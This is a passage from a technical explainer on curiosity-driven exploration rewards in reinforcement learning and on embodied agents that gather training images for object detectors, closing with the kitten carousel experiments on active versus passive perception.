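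The team tested pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to get past many traps before scoring. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the pseudo-count reward, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Prediction error is a different measure, which needs no record of visits. The agent trains a network f, a simple world model, to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Its reward is the size of the mistake:

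novelty reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and φ converts the next image into a short list of features so that irrelevant pixels matter less. A situation is new if the agent can't predict what its action will do there. A robot that has never pulled a dishcloth off a mug will predict the result badly and earn a high reward, but after a few dozen pulls it will earn little.

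In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used, although they never saw the score during training. The researchers suggest that this is partly because game designers lead players towards new things as they progress. Real places such as kitchens aren't designed that way, so game scores may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. In a nine-room maze with a single reward in the last room, agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that also received the novelty reward typically learned to reach it every time.

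In random network distillation, the agent predicts something that has nothing to do with what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f whose numbers are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the images that the agent collects:

novelty reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is meaningless, but f̂ copies it well only on images similar to those it has trained on. A large error therefore means the image is unfamiliar. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

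The reward takes little computation and works with images. Without using the game score, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The best agent, which also used the score, often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Most of these runs took nearly two billion frames, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the pseudo-count agent, which found 15 rooms in 50 million frames.

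The fourth measure is disagreement. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict the next observation. Each started from different random numbers and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

novelty reward = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

where k is the number of networks and f̄ is their average prediction. When the agent has plenty of experience of a situation, the networks have all learned much the same answer. When it has little, their guesses differ. The idea comes from active learning, and Waymo's researchers used a similar one when they looked for vehicles on which five detectors disagreed.

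The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can compute the reward before it moves. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly instead of by trial and error. On a real robot arm, 67% of their policy's actions touched objects it hadn't trained with, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error policy learned by trial and error, and in simulation the direct method alone made learning about ten times faster, so the gap can't be attributed only to the reward.

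Disagreement also needs more computation. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the group of predictors had 26.5 million adjustable numbers, ten times as many as a single predictor.

### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static. Each frame is random, so its predictions stay wrong and it keeps getting rewarded. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. Rain on a window could have the same effect.

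Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error in their work on random network distillation. Only one is a sign of novelty, which is that the agent has seen too few similar examples. Error can also occur because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks necessary information or capacity, or because training failed to find the best predictor.

Burda and colleagues put the television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough.

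A coin toss shows why disagreement helps. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent has seen. But the predictors in a group all move towards 0.5, so their disagreement shrinks. After 100 tosses it is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the prediction error. Pathak and colleagues also ran the maze test. Their agent did about as well as one trained on prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one.

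Random network distillation partly solves this problem, because the right answer for each image is fixed. But every frame of static is an image the agent hasn't seen before, so the reward can stay high for a long time.

Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, meaning how much the predictor has improved:

novelty reward = error before the update − error after it

The coin's error stays at 0.25, so the agent earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If a new room's error falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the agent earns 0.20. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), rewarding the drop in error was the first solution anyone proposed, in the early 1990s. For a long time it took too much computation to use with images.

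Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, made this less computationally demanding by adding a second network, g, which learns to estimate how large the predictor's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is g's estimate minus the current error, with both on a logarithmic scale. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version of the task, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

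| Novelty reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The method in the last row ignores noise that the agent cannot influence, such as rain. It does not protect against noise that the agent's own action sets off, and its coverage fell by 86%.

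Disagreement covered the most without noise. Learning progress had the highest average coverage with noise, but its six-point lead is small compared with the variation between its five runs. Hou and colleagues also ran ten trials per method in a three-room maze, where learning progress did best in both noisy versions and came a close second in the noiseless one. For a robot in an ordinary home, either reward looks much safer than plain prediction error, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

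### Which rewards explored buildings best?

Mazes and toy cars are much simpler than homes. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman, 2020) compared exploration methods in simulations made from scans of real buildings. One collection had 15 small, cluttered homes and offices, with an average of 9.7 square metres of floor to move around on. The other had 90 larger buildings, averaging 516 square metres.

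Every learned agent used the same type of network. It first imitated the routes of a program that knew the layout, then trained on one of four rewards:

- Prediction error, as above.
- Visit counts, with the floor divided into squares 30 or 50 centimetres wide. The reward was proportional to 1/√n, where n was the number of visits to the current square.
- Area seen, which rewards looking at parts of the building rather than standing in them. The researchers adjusted it so that areas the agent had seen only a few times still earned something.
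- Reconstruction, which rewards views that help the agent predict what it would see elsewhere, such as whether there is a door at a spot it hasn't visited.

The agents then had 200 steps to explore an unfamiliar small building, or 500 for a large one. Three measures recorded how much floor area, how many objects and how many distinctive landmarks they visited. Three more tested whether the information they gathered was useful for navigating to a point, working out where a photograph was taken, and predicting what was visible at a given location.

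In the small buildings, area seen ranked first overall, followed by reconstruction, visit counts and prediction error. In the large buildings, visit counts ranked first and area seen second, with reconstruction tied with area seen or just behind it. Prediction error was last again. The table shows the area visited in the large buildings as a share of what the best program with full knowledge of the layout achieved.

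| Method | Share of area visited |
|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.62 |
| Going to the nearest unexplored edge of the map | 0.58 |
| Area seen | 0.52 |
| Reconstruction | 0.51 |
| Imitation only | 0.45 |
| Prediction error | 0.32 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the change in order to the layout. In a cluttered room, a good viewing angle reveals much more than a bad one, so rewarding the agent for what it sees works well. In a large building, an agent that starts in the middle and explores one half has to walk back through familiar rooms to reach the other half. Rewards for new views give it little incentive to do so. A reward based on visit counts shrinks gradually with repeated visits, so the agent still receives some reward on the way back. In one building, only the visit-count agent got through a narrow corridor to the other side.

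The second method in the table uses no learning. The robot builds a map and keeps heading for the boundary between explored and unexplored space. With a perfect map, it visited 75% of the area, more than any learned method, but it got worse quickly when the robot's estimate of its own position was noisy. The learned methods handled that noise better.

Prediction error may have done badly for reasons other than the reward itself. A single view shows only a small part of a building, so the agent needs a good memory to predict what comes next. When its predictor worked from images without memory, it learned nothing useful in the large buildings. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also note that the method works best with many simulations running at once, which they didn't have the resources to do. They didn't test random network distillation or disagreement.

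None of the six measures shows whether the images would train a better recogniser. For example, an agent can visit every square of floor without looking up at the mug. A reward based on an object detector's errors would address this problem more directly.

### Do exploratory recordings train better policies?

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether exploration produces better training data for control. Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

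1. An agent moves a simulated body around for a novelty reward, without any task.
2. A program goes through the recording and gives each step the score it would have earned on a chosen task.
3. A new policy learns from the scored recording, without moving the body again.

For comparison, they used recordings of an agent learning to make a two-legged body stand up. They then trained policies on each kind of data to stand, walk, run and flip. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. The standing data worked well for standing but didn't transfer to the other tasks.

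A mixture of 25% exploratory data and 75% task data did nearly as well on new tasks as exploratory data alone, with the total held at a million steps. Adding a novelty reward to the task reward during collection was less reliable. Data collected this way for standing also worked for walking, but data collected for running forwards didn't work well for running backwards.

More exploration wasn't always better. On a simulated arm that had to reach for a target, data from random movements beat data from all eight exploration methods. The exploring agents took the arm to unusual positions outside the area where the targets were, while random movements kept the hand near its starting point. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues proposed a penalty for straying too far from tasks that people care about, which might help here.

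The learning method also had to suit the data. The best results came from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses the scores to identify which recorded actions led to good outcomes. Imitation failed on the exploratory data because it copies useless actions along with useful ones. This is a problem for vision-language-action models that learn by imitating demonstrations, since adding hours of a robot's wandering to the demonstrations could teach the model to wander.

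Yarats and colleagues gave their policies the positions and speeds of the body's parts rather than camera images, and scored every step with a formula. A household robot would need some way to judge from video whether it had uncovered a mug. The body and its surroundings also stayed the same between collection and testing, so the experiments show transfer to new tasks but did not test transfer to new places.

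### Practice on some levels, a test on others

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in environments they hadn't trained in. Yiding Jiang's statement that better exploration could double performance on unseen Procgen levels comes from this paper.

They began with a grid of five by five squares. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a neighbouring corner. In the test it started from a different corner. One agent usually took the best action it knew and occasionally a random one. It soon learned the direct route along the edge and had little reason to learn about the rest of the grid. The other agent added a bonus for actions it had seldom tried:

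bonus = c × √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the total number of steps so far and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents learned the training route, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner. Its detours had been useless for the training task and turned out to be what it needed for the test.

For Procgen, the researchers used disagreement about future score rather than about the next image. Several predictors estimate how many points each action will eventually lead to, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

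Q(s, a) + φ × σ(s, a)

where Q is the average estimate, σ measures how much the predictors disagree, and φ sets how adventurous the agent is. Different copies of the agent used different levels of adventurousness, which made the data more varied.

The agent explored according to only the uncertainty that more data could remove. Some uncertainty remains however much data it gathers, because the same screen can appear in several levels with different outcomes, and even a perfect predictor may be unable to identify the level. This is another form of the noisy TV problem, except that the unpredictability comes from the hidden level instead of a noisy screen. When the agent explored according to its total uncertainty, it did much worse on the test levels.

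The full method more than doubled the average of the middle half of scores on the test levels, and nearly tripled the median, compared with the algorithm it was built on. That algorithm was a poor starting point, since algorithms of its type had been weak on Procgen. On the plain average, the full method only about matched the best rival, which used a different type of algorithm. The improvement is still good evidence that exploration matters, because agents with only the disagreement bonus or only the varied levels of adventurousness did worse than agents with both.

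In his 2025 essay, Jiang reports that in later work, better exploration also allowed larger networks and more computation to improve results on unseen levels.

### Starting from what a language model expects

The random agent in the corridor has no information about which actions are likely to be right, but a language model trained on a large amount of text does. Jiang argues that this training does much of the exploration in advance. If the model has a 90% chance of choosing the right action at each of the 20 positions, it reaches the end in 12% of tries, compared with one in a million for random choice. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the successful attempts, which it could not do if every attempt failed.

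Jiang uses the same idea to explain why small language models reason much better after training on the written reasoning of larger ones. He thinks the small models have enough capacity but rarely find a good solution by themselves.

Language models mostly explore by sampling from their own predictions. Developers can raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common, or reward the model for varied choices. Jiang considers these methods fairly simple, and the outputs they can reach still depend heavily on the model's existing predictions.

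The corridor shows why that is a problem for rare situations. Suppose the model gives the right action a 90% chance at 19 positions but only a 0.1% chance at the last one, where the right action is unusual. It then succeeds about once in 7,400 tries. Doubling the temperature raises the 0.1% to about 3% but lowers each 90% to 75%, so the model succeeds slightly less often, about once in 7,700 tries. An agent that used the model's expectations and also recorded what it had tried would take the likely actions at the first 19 positions, find that the likely action at the last one fails, and try the other.

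## Does moving a camera through a building yield better training images?

Object detectors trained on internet photographs usually work better indoors after further training on images that an agent recorded while moving through buildings. When those images are correctly labeled, even a randomly wandering agent can provide much of the improvement. The choice of route matters more when the agent has to work out the labels itself.

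### From internet photographs to indoor images

Most of the studies follow the same recipe:

1. A detector trains on labelled internet photographs, usually from a collection called COCO. It learns to draw a box around each object and name its category.
2. Researchers give the detector to an agent in a building. Most use Habitat, a simulator that displays 3D scans of real interiors from collections such as Gibson, Matterport and Replica.
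3. A policy decides where the agent goes, and its camera records an image at each step.
4. People label the images, or the agent attaches pseudo-labels.
5. The detector trains on the new images, and the researchers test it in the same buildings or in new ones.

In the simulator, correct labels require no extra labeling work, because the scans come with a record of what each object is. The scores below are AP50, which is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

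### Rewarding inconsistent labels

Chaplot and colleagues trained an agent to look for useful images using *semantic curiosity*, which rewards the agent when the detector gives one object different labels from different viewpoints. At least one of those labels must be wrong, and the conflict can be detected without knowing which. Rewarding the agent for each detector mistake would instead require correct labels, and they trained the policy on 10 million frames, far too many for people to label.

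To compare viewpoints, the agent keeps a floor plan divided into small cells, with a separate layer for each category. A cell in the "chair" layer changes from 0 to 1 when the detector finds a chair there, and it stays at 1. The reward is the growth of the whole map in one step:

reward = λ × (sum of all cells now − sum of all cells one step ago)

where λ is a constant. Suppose a chair covers 20 cells. The agent earns 20λ when the detector first labels it a chair, and nothing for further views with the same label. If the detector calls it a couch from the side, 20 cells change in the "couch" layer and the agent earns another 20λ. The agent therefore gains from finding new objects and from circling those that confuse the detector.

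Chaplot and colleagues trained the policy in 72 Gibson scenes. They then sent the agent on five routes of 300 steps through each of 50 Matterport scenes, which gave 75,000 images with correct labels for five categories: chairs, beds, toilets, couches and potted plants. They did the same with several other policies and tested the resulting detectors in 11 other Matterport scenes. The middle columns of the table show how the agents behaved in a separate set of Replica scenes.

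| How the agent moved | Area explored (random = 1) | Objects detected | AP50 in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indoor training | – | – | 31.7 |
| Random steps | 1.0 | 83 | 37.4 |
| Prediction error | 1.4 | 112 | 37.3 |
| As many detections as possible | 1.3 | 382 | 35.3 |
| As much area as possible | 2.1 | 204 | 36.6 |
| Active Neural SLAM (area, with a map and planned routes) | 2.4 | 232 | 38.5 |
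| Semantic curiosity | 2.0 | 292 | 40.0 |

The comparison is fair in the most important ways, since every policy had the same number of images, the same labelling and the same scenes. Semantic curiosity improved the detector by 8.2 points, and random steps improved it by 5.7. Almost all of semantic curiosity's lead over random steps came from beds and potted plants, and it had no lead on toilets. The paper gives the best score for each policy and no measure of variation between runs, so the 1.5-point lead over Active Neural SLAM is weak evidence that semantic curiosity is better.

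Seeing more of a building did not reliably produce better training images. The simpler of the two area-seeking agents explored twice as much as the random agent, but its images trained a slightly worse detector. Before any indoor training, the detector scored 51.0 on that agent's images and 39.2 on the semantic curiosity agent's, which suggests it could already handle many of the extra views.

### How good is the random baseline?

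An agent that picks each step at random keeps turning back and stays near its starting point. A stronger baseline is an agent that picks a random reachable spot, walks there and then picks another. Both agents collect images passively.

*Look Around and Learn* (Scarpellini, Rosa and colleagues, 2023) used random goals as a baseline policy. Each policy collected 7,500 frames in Gibson scenes, and the team tested the resulting detectors on 4,000 images from other scenes. With correct labels, random goals raised AP50 by 6.9 points, from 40.3 to 47.2. That beat five other policies, including semantic curiosity at 44.7. Only the team's own policy did better, gaining 7.7 points to reach 48.0.

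Scarpellini and colleagues suggest that random goals produced the most varied images, and that variety helps when the labels are correct. Their test may be unfair to the rival policies, because they had to rebuild some of them without public code and trained every policy for only 250,000 steps. Still, the result suggests that the random steps in the 2020 study were a weak baseline.

The choice of frames can matter as much as the route. In *Learning to Explore Informative Trajectories and Samples for Embodied Perception*, Jing and Kong (2023) pointed out that the semantic-curiosity map is flat, so a potted plant standing on a table looks like one object with two labels. They used a 3D map instead, and labeled only images where the detector gave at least one object's second-choice category a score above 0.1. They trained their detectors on about 20,000 images from 54 Matterport scenes and tested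 them in 10 others.

| Route and choice of frames | AP50 in new scenes |
|---|---|
| No indoor training | 27.0 |
| Random steps, all frames | 31.1 |
| Semantic curiosity, all frames | 32.5 |
| Semantic curiosity, uncertain frames only | 33.4 |
| Jing and Kong's route, all frames | 33.1 |
| Jing and Kong's route, uncertain frames only | 34.1 |

Choosing which frames to label added about 0.9 points on either route, and the better route added about 0.7 points whichever way the frames were chosen. With a stricter threshold, 9,000 images from the new method worked as well as 20,000 from semantic curiosity. The comparison didn't include a random route with only the uncertain frames labelled, so it doesn't show how much active learning can do without an active route. An agent that discards frames also has to travel further to collect 20,000, so the methods were matched on the number of labels but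 not on distance.

### Explored buildings and new ones

A robot that will work in one home can train there, but a manufacturer needs a detector that works in homes no robot has visited. *ALP* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested both cases. Its agent explored 25 Gibson scenes, with random network distillation providing the reward. The agent's vision network also learned to infer which eight moves the agent had made from the frames recorded along the way.

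ALP scored 50.3 in five new scenes, compared with 37.1 for ordinary random network distillation. The ALP agent both collected different images and started its detector from different features, so Liang and colleagues separated the two effects by training the same starting network on each agent's images. With ALP's own features, the detector scored only 2.0 points higher on ALP's images than on those from ordinary random network distillation. With two networks pretrained on ImageNet as starting points, the differences were 4.7 and 7.8 points.

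The next table uses one of those ImageNet networks throughout, with 250,000 labelled images per agent.

| Source of the images | AP50 in explored scenes | AP50 in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 65.6 | 43.6 |
| Active Neural SLAM | 80.1 | 43.8 |
| Random network distillation | 87.2 | 48.1 |
| ALP | 88.8 | 52.8 |

Detectors trained on images collected by Active Neural SLAM scored 14.5 points higher than those trained on images from random steps when tested in the scenes where the images were collected, and 0.2 points higher in other scenes. An agent that explores a whole building records most of the furniture that will appear in a test there, so a detector can learn to recognize those particular chairs without getting much better at recognizing chairs in general. Large gains in a building the agent has explored are therefore poor evidence that it gathered broader training data.

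Training on the ALP images did give better results in new scenes, by 9.2 points over training on images from random steps. But there were only five new scenes, and the random agent again took random steps instead of walking to random goals. The ranking also depended on the starting network. With the other ImageNet network, training on images from random network distillation gave a slightly lower score in new scenes than training on images from random steps, 42.9 against 43.3. Every agent collected 10,000 images in each of the same 25 scenes, so many of the images must have shown the same furniture.

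Jing and Kong tested a detector in a house that a real robot had explored. The robot collected 170 difficult images in the 60-square-metre house, and training on them raised the detector's AP50 from 79.1 to 97.3 on 50 random images. This is a very good result from 170 labels for someone who wants a robot for that house. It doesn't show that choosing difficult images caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't report results for a detector trained on 170 random images from the same house.

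### Labels from agreement between views

A photograph from the web usually shows its subject from only one angle. An agent can walk around a mug and record it from many angles. If it knows where its camera was for each frame, it can tell that the frames all show the same object, and it can use the label from a clear view to label a confusing one.

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Another is to trust the single view with the highest score. Here is how they would label four mugs, each seen from three sides:

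| Mug | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Majority vote | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mug | mug 0.95 | mug 0.80 | bowl 0.60 | mug | mug |
| Mug half under a cloth | bowl 0.60 | bowl 0.55 | mug 0.95 | bowl | mug |
| Mug with a worn handle | mug 0.80 | mug 0.75 | bowl 0.95 | mug | bowl |
| Mug shaped like an owl | jug 0.95 | jug 0.90 | mug 0.60 | jug | jug |

Both rules correct the third view of the plain mug, which gives the detector a new training example from an angle it had misread. But for the owl mug, they replace the only correct label with the common mistake, and training then makes the detector more likely to call such mugs jugs from every side.

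Whether voting helps depends on how often the detector is right to begin with. Suppose there are only two possible labels and each view is wrong independently with probability e. A vote over three views is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 20%, voting cuts the error rate to about 10%. If e is 60%, voting raises it to 65%, and a vote over 25 views raises it to 85%. These figures assume that views are independent, but a cloth that hides the handle from one angle often hides it from the next, so extra views usually raise or lower the error rate by less than this. Voting still works worst on the objects that the detector usually gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

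*Move to See Better* (Fang, Jain and colleagues, 2021) took its labels from clear views instead of a vote. The agent wandered at random until the detector was confident about an object, then recorded it from 25 positions. It used measured distances to pick out the object's shape in 3D and projected that shape into all 25 images as a pseudo-label. Training on these labels raised average precision on vehicles from 68.2 to 80.2 in a simulated town the agent had not visited, compared with 93.8 for training on correct labels. In new indoor scenes, the average rose from 19.7 to 27.4, compared with 41.6 for correct labels.

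The method failed on beds, which the indoor average does not show. The pseudo-labels for beds were slightly less accurate than the detector's original output, and the retrained detector's score on beds fell from 15.2 to 5.6. When a human correctly labelled each object in one of its 25 views, the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels in the training scenes rose from 26.2 to 44.6, but those for beds were still slightly less accurate than the detector's original output. Fang and colleagues did not compare different routes, so their study supports labelling across views but not any particular way of exploring.

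### Routes that make the labels better

In *SEAL*, Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues (2021) designed the agent's route to suit this kind of labelling. The agent builds a 3D map out of five-centimetre cubes and stores the detector's highest score for each category in each cube. Its reward is the number of cubes that score above 0.9 for at least one category. This encourages it to keep moving round an object until one view produces a confident label, whereas semantic curiosity encourages it to look for views that produce conflicting labels. Each cube is then assigned its highest-scoring category, and the map is used to label every frame.

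SEAL raised AP50 in five new scenes from 34.8 to 40.0 without using human labels from the buildings. Letting the agent explore each test scene for 300 steps raised AP50 to 41.2. In a separate task of finding a named object, an agent succeeded 61.1% of the time with the improved detector, up from 54.4%.

SEAL's gain depended on both its route and its labels. Its route reached only 35.4 when the detector trained on its own uncorrected output. With SEAL's labelling method, random steps also reached only 35.4, heading for unexplored areas 37.4, and semantic curiosity 38.4. Random steps thus accounted for 0.6 points of the 5.2-point gain, a much smaller share than in the studies with correct labels. This is probably because a frame with a pseudo-label, unlike one with a correct label, is useful only if the agent has also seen the object from a better angle.

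SEAL treats cubes that never score above 0.9 as containing no object. If the detector never recognises a half-covered mug with confidence, SEAL labels the mug as background in every frame, and the detector learns to ignore it. According to the paper, the method also amplifies confident mistakes. Some human help reduces these problems. Adding correct labels for the ten most uncertain frames in each test scene to the map raised AP50 to 42.6, compared with 35.1 from training on those ten frames without the map.

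Scarpellini and colleagues went back to rewarding disagreement, but resolved it before training the detector. For each object in the 3D map, their agent averages the detector's class probabilities over all views and measures disagreement as the entropy of that average. If one view gives 90% mug and 10% bowl and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% each and the disagreement is one bit, the maximum for two classes. The agent seeks out objects with high disagreement. The detector then trains on a single label for each object and on the averaged probabilities, which preserve some of the detector's uncertainty. Training also makes the network's features for different views of the same object more alike.

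Choosing routes that sought disagreement, then resolving it in the training labels, raised the detector's AP50 in new scenes from 40.3 to 46.6. Random goals with the same labelling method reached 41.9, and the team's version of SEAL reached 43.0. Seeking disagreement is harmful if nothing resolves it. When the detector trained on its raw output from the same routes, AP50 fell to 38.7.

The result is sensitive to the weight that training gives to the averaged probabilities. The method scored 46.6 with a weight of 0.7, but 41.1 with a weight of 0 and 41.5 with a weight of 1. At weights of 0 and 1, heading for unexplored areas worked better. The advantage of seeking disagreement therefore depends on careful tuning, which is difficult in a home with no labelled images to tune on.

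The team also tried the policy on a wheeled humanoid robot in two real indoor spaces. AP50 rose from 55.8 to 65.6 with the policy, compared with 56.7 for random goals and 56.0 for routes chosen by a person. The test had only 20 images, so a few objects could account for much of the difference. Half of the images came from the places where the robot had collected data.

### Do stronger vision models still gain?

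Most of these studies improved Mask R-CNN, a detector from 2017, or a similar model. Newer models start from much more data, and researchers disagree about whether experience in buildings will remain important. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind argues that large video models trained on web data can become general-purpose vision systems. His co-author Yuki Asano objects that today's best systems train once on assembled datasets and then stay essentially fixed, and he wants systems that keep learning from what they see.

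*Embodied Image Captioning* (Galliena, Apicella and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models, CoCa and BLIP-2, which describe objects in words. An agent explored each scanned building for 300 steps and collected captions of every object from different sides. A language model then combined each object's captions into one, using how often each caption had occurred. The researchers note that this kind of majority vote fails when most of the captions repeat the same mistake.

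Both models improved in new buildings. SPICE measures, from 0 to 100, how well the objects and attributes in a caption match those in a human one. BLIP-2's SPICE score rose from 23.0 to about 30 or more with every route. Random goals gave the highest score, 32.2, compared with 30.8 for a policy that sought out conflicting captions, but that policy did better on a measure of similarity in meaning, with 71.0 against 69.5. These figures come from one of the two building collections and one version of the training.

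Without any such training, ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o1 model, scored 29.6 on SPICE, better than the original BLIP-2 and slightly worse than the retrained one. Part of BLIP-2's gain may come from learning the short, uniform style of the combined captions rather than from better recognition. Every route had the same number of steps, but some may have produced more usable images than others. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) applies the approach to a vision-language agent, which learns to describe an object the same way in every frame where it appears. Its combined captions leave out details that depend on the viewpoint.

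A large model can also label training images for a smaller one. In *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection*, Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues (2026) used OWLv2, which finds objects from a written description, to label images from a robot dog, and a person corrected its mistakes. OWLv2 took about 4.5 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so the robot itself ran YOLOv5, a much faster detector. Small models are worth improving as long as the strongest ones are too slow for a robot's own computer.

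Most of the study took place in simulated houses. In each of ten houses, the agent could take up to 4,000 steps and have up to 200 images labelled, spread over ten rounds. It counted the objects that the detector found in one frame but missed or labelled differently in the overlapping part of the next. It used this count to plan its route and pick images for labelling, and it dropped images that resembled ones it already had.

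Crassous and colleagues compared the planned route with a random walk, a route towards unexplored areas, and one with stops at random spots to look in every direction. All four used the same rule for picking images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the route better than most earlier ones. The planned route did better than the other three over ten houses with ten runs each. But the tests took place in the same houses the robot had explored, after initial training in 64 others, so they show how well a robot adapts to one home.

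Twenty images picked at random contained 14 objects to label on average, while twenty picked for disagreement contained 53. If labellers charge by the box, the second batch costs nearly four times as much. The number of objects doesn't fully explain the better results, though, because picking images by entropy produced 86 objects per round and a worse detector than picking for disagreement.

The robot dog experiment provides little evidence about choosing routes, because the selection process had used every available route by the end. The researchers recorded 50 routes in one room beforehand, and the process used ten in each of five rounds. Choosing images by disagreement still beat choosing them at random, but by less than in simulation.

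The simulated houses contain small objects such as mugs and books, while the earlier detection studies mostly tested furniture. The agent could tilt its camera, and the robot dog could crouch, whereas the agents in SEAL and ALP could only move forwards and turn. Tilting and crouching make it easier to photograph a mug from below. AP50 scores don't show whether the agents took such photos, because they don't separate unusual views from ordinary ones.

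## Does the benefit come from acting, or from the varied views that acting brings?

An agent that circles a half-covered mug with its camera can benefit in three ways. It sees the mug from many sides. It has a record of how it moved before each picture, so it can learn that a step to the left brings the handle into view. And if its policy responds to its own mistakes, it collects more examples of whatever it currently gets wrong.

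What a robot company should pay for depends on which of these matters most. If varied views are enough, people with head-mounted cameras can supply them. If the learner has to link each action to the change it caused, the company also needs a record of the movements. If the data have to fit the learner's current weaknesses, a fixed dataset won't work, because those weaknesses change during training. The simplest way to keep the data matched to them is to let the learner act.

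To isolate one cause, researchers can give two learners the same data apart from one ingredient:

| Possible cause | What both learners receive | What only one learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Varied views | The same objects and labels, and equally many images | Images from many angles instead of one |
| Knowing what each action did | The same images in the same order | A correct record of the action before each image |
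| Data that fit the learner's weaknesses | The same images, actions and outcomes | Control over what happens next |

To test whether data is especially suited to the learner that collected it, researchers train a passive learner on everything an active learner records. If the passive learner does just as well, the benefit comes from the data itself, regardless of which learner collected it. If it does worse, the data was better suited to the active learner.

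For recognising objects, though perhaps not for learning to act, the studies in scanned buildings suggest that the benefit comes from varied views. Most of their detectors learned without a record of the agent's movements, although ALP's vision network did use one. When the labels were correct, walking to random spots also produced a detector nearly as good as the best policy's, even though a random route doesn't respond to the detector's weaknesses.

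### One kitten walked and the other rode

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled along a carriage carrying the other, so the two had similar views. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020), a review of this research, Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop visual skills.

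A follow-up experiment in 1970 ruled out the possibility that carried kittens had merely become reluctant to move. Each kitten walked with one eye uncovered and was carried with the other uncovered. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 a team led by Richard Walk gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the drop from the step, though neither could walk around. Walk's team concluded that carried kittens fail because they pay too little attention. But the kittens in Walk's study could move their heads and eyes freely, so they weren't entirely passive.

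Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, discuss two further problems. First, a carried kitten may see the drop well but not have learned what to do with its legs in response. They raise the second problem about a later version of the experiment, which used mice in virtual reality. A passive animal still moves its legs, and when its view changes for unrelated reasons, it gets misleading information about what its movements do. It could fail because of this misleading information rather than because it lacks control.

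Held's experiments with people suggest that the link between their own movements and what they see matters more than control over where they go. Volunteers wore prism goggles, which shift everything they see to one side. They adapted when they walked around, but not when they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they drove it themselves. However, several other teams found no difference between active and passive movement, and some saw people adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, researchers mostly agreed that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

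Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove the scrambled link between movement and sensation. They seated 35 pairs of blindfolded adults on opposite sides of a box, each holding one end of the same sliding bar. A sensor made the bar's handles vibrate according to the distance of nearby objects. One person slid the bar while the other's hand moved with it, and both judged which of two objects was wider. The study found no evidence that controlling the movement mattered in itself. This is a weak test because several participants said they solved the task with tricks that didn't involve sensing space. Adults with developed senses may also differ from kittens raised in the dark.

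### One screenshot or many frames

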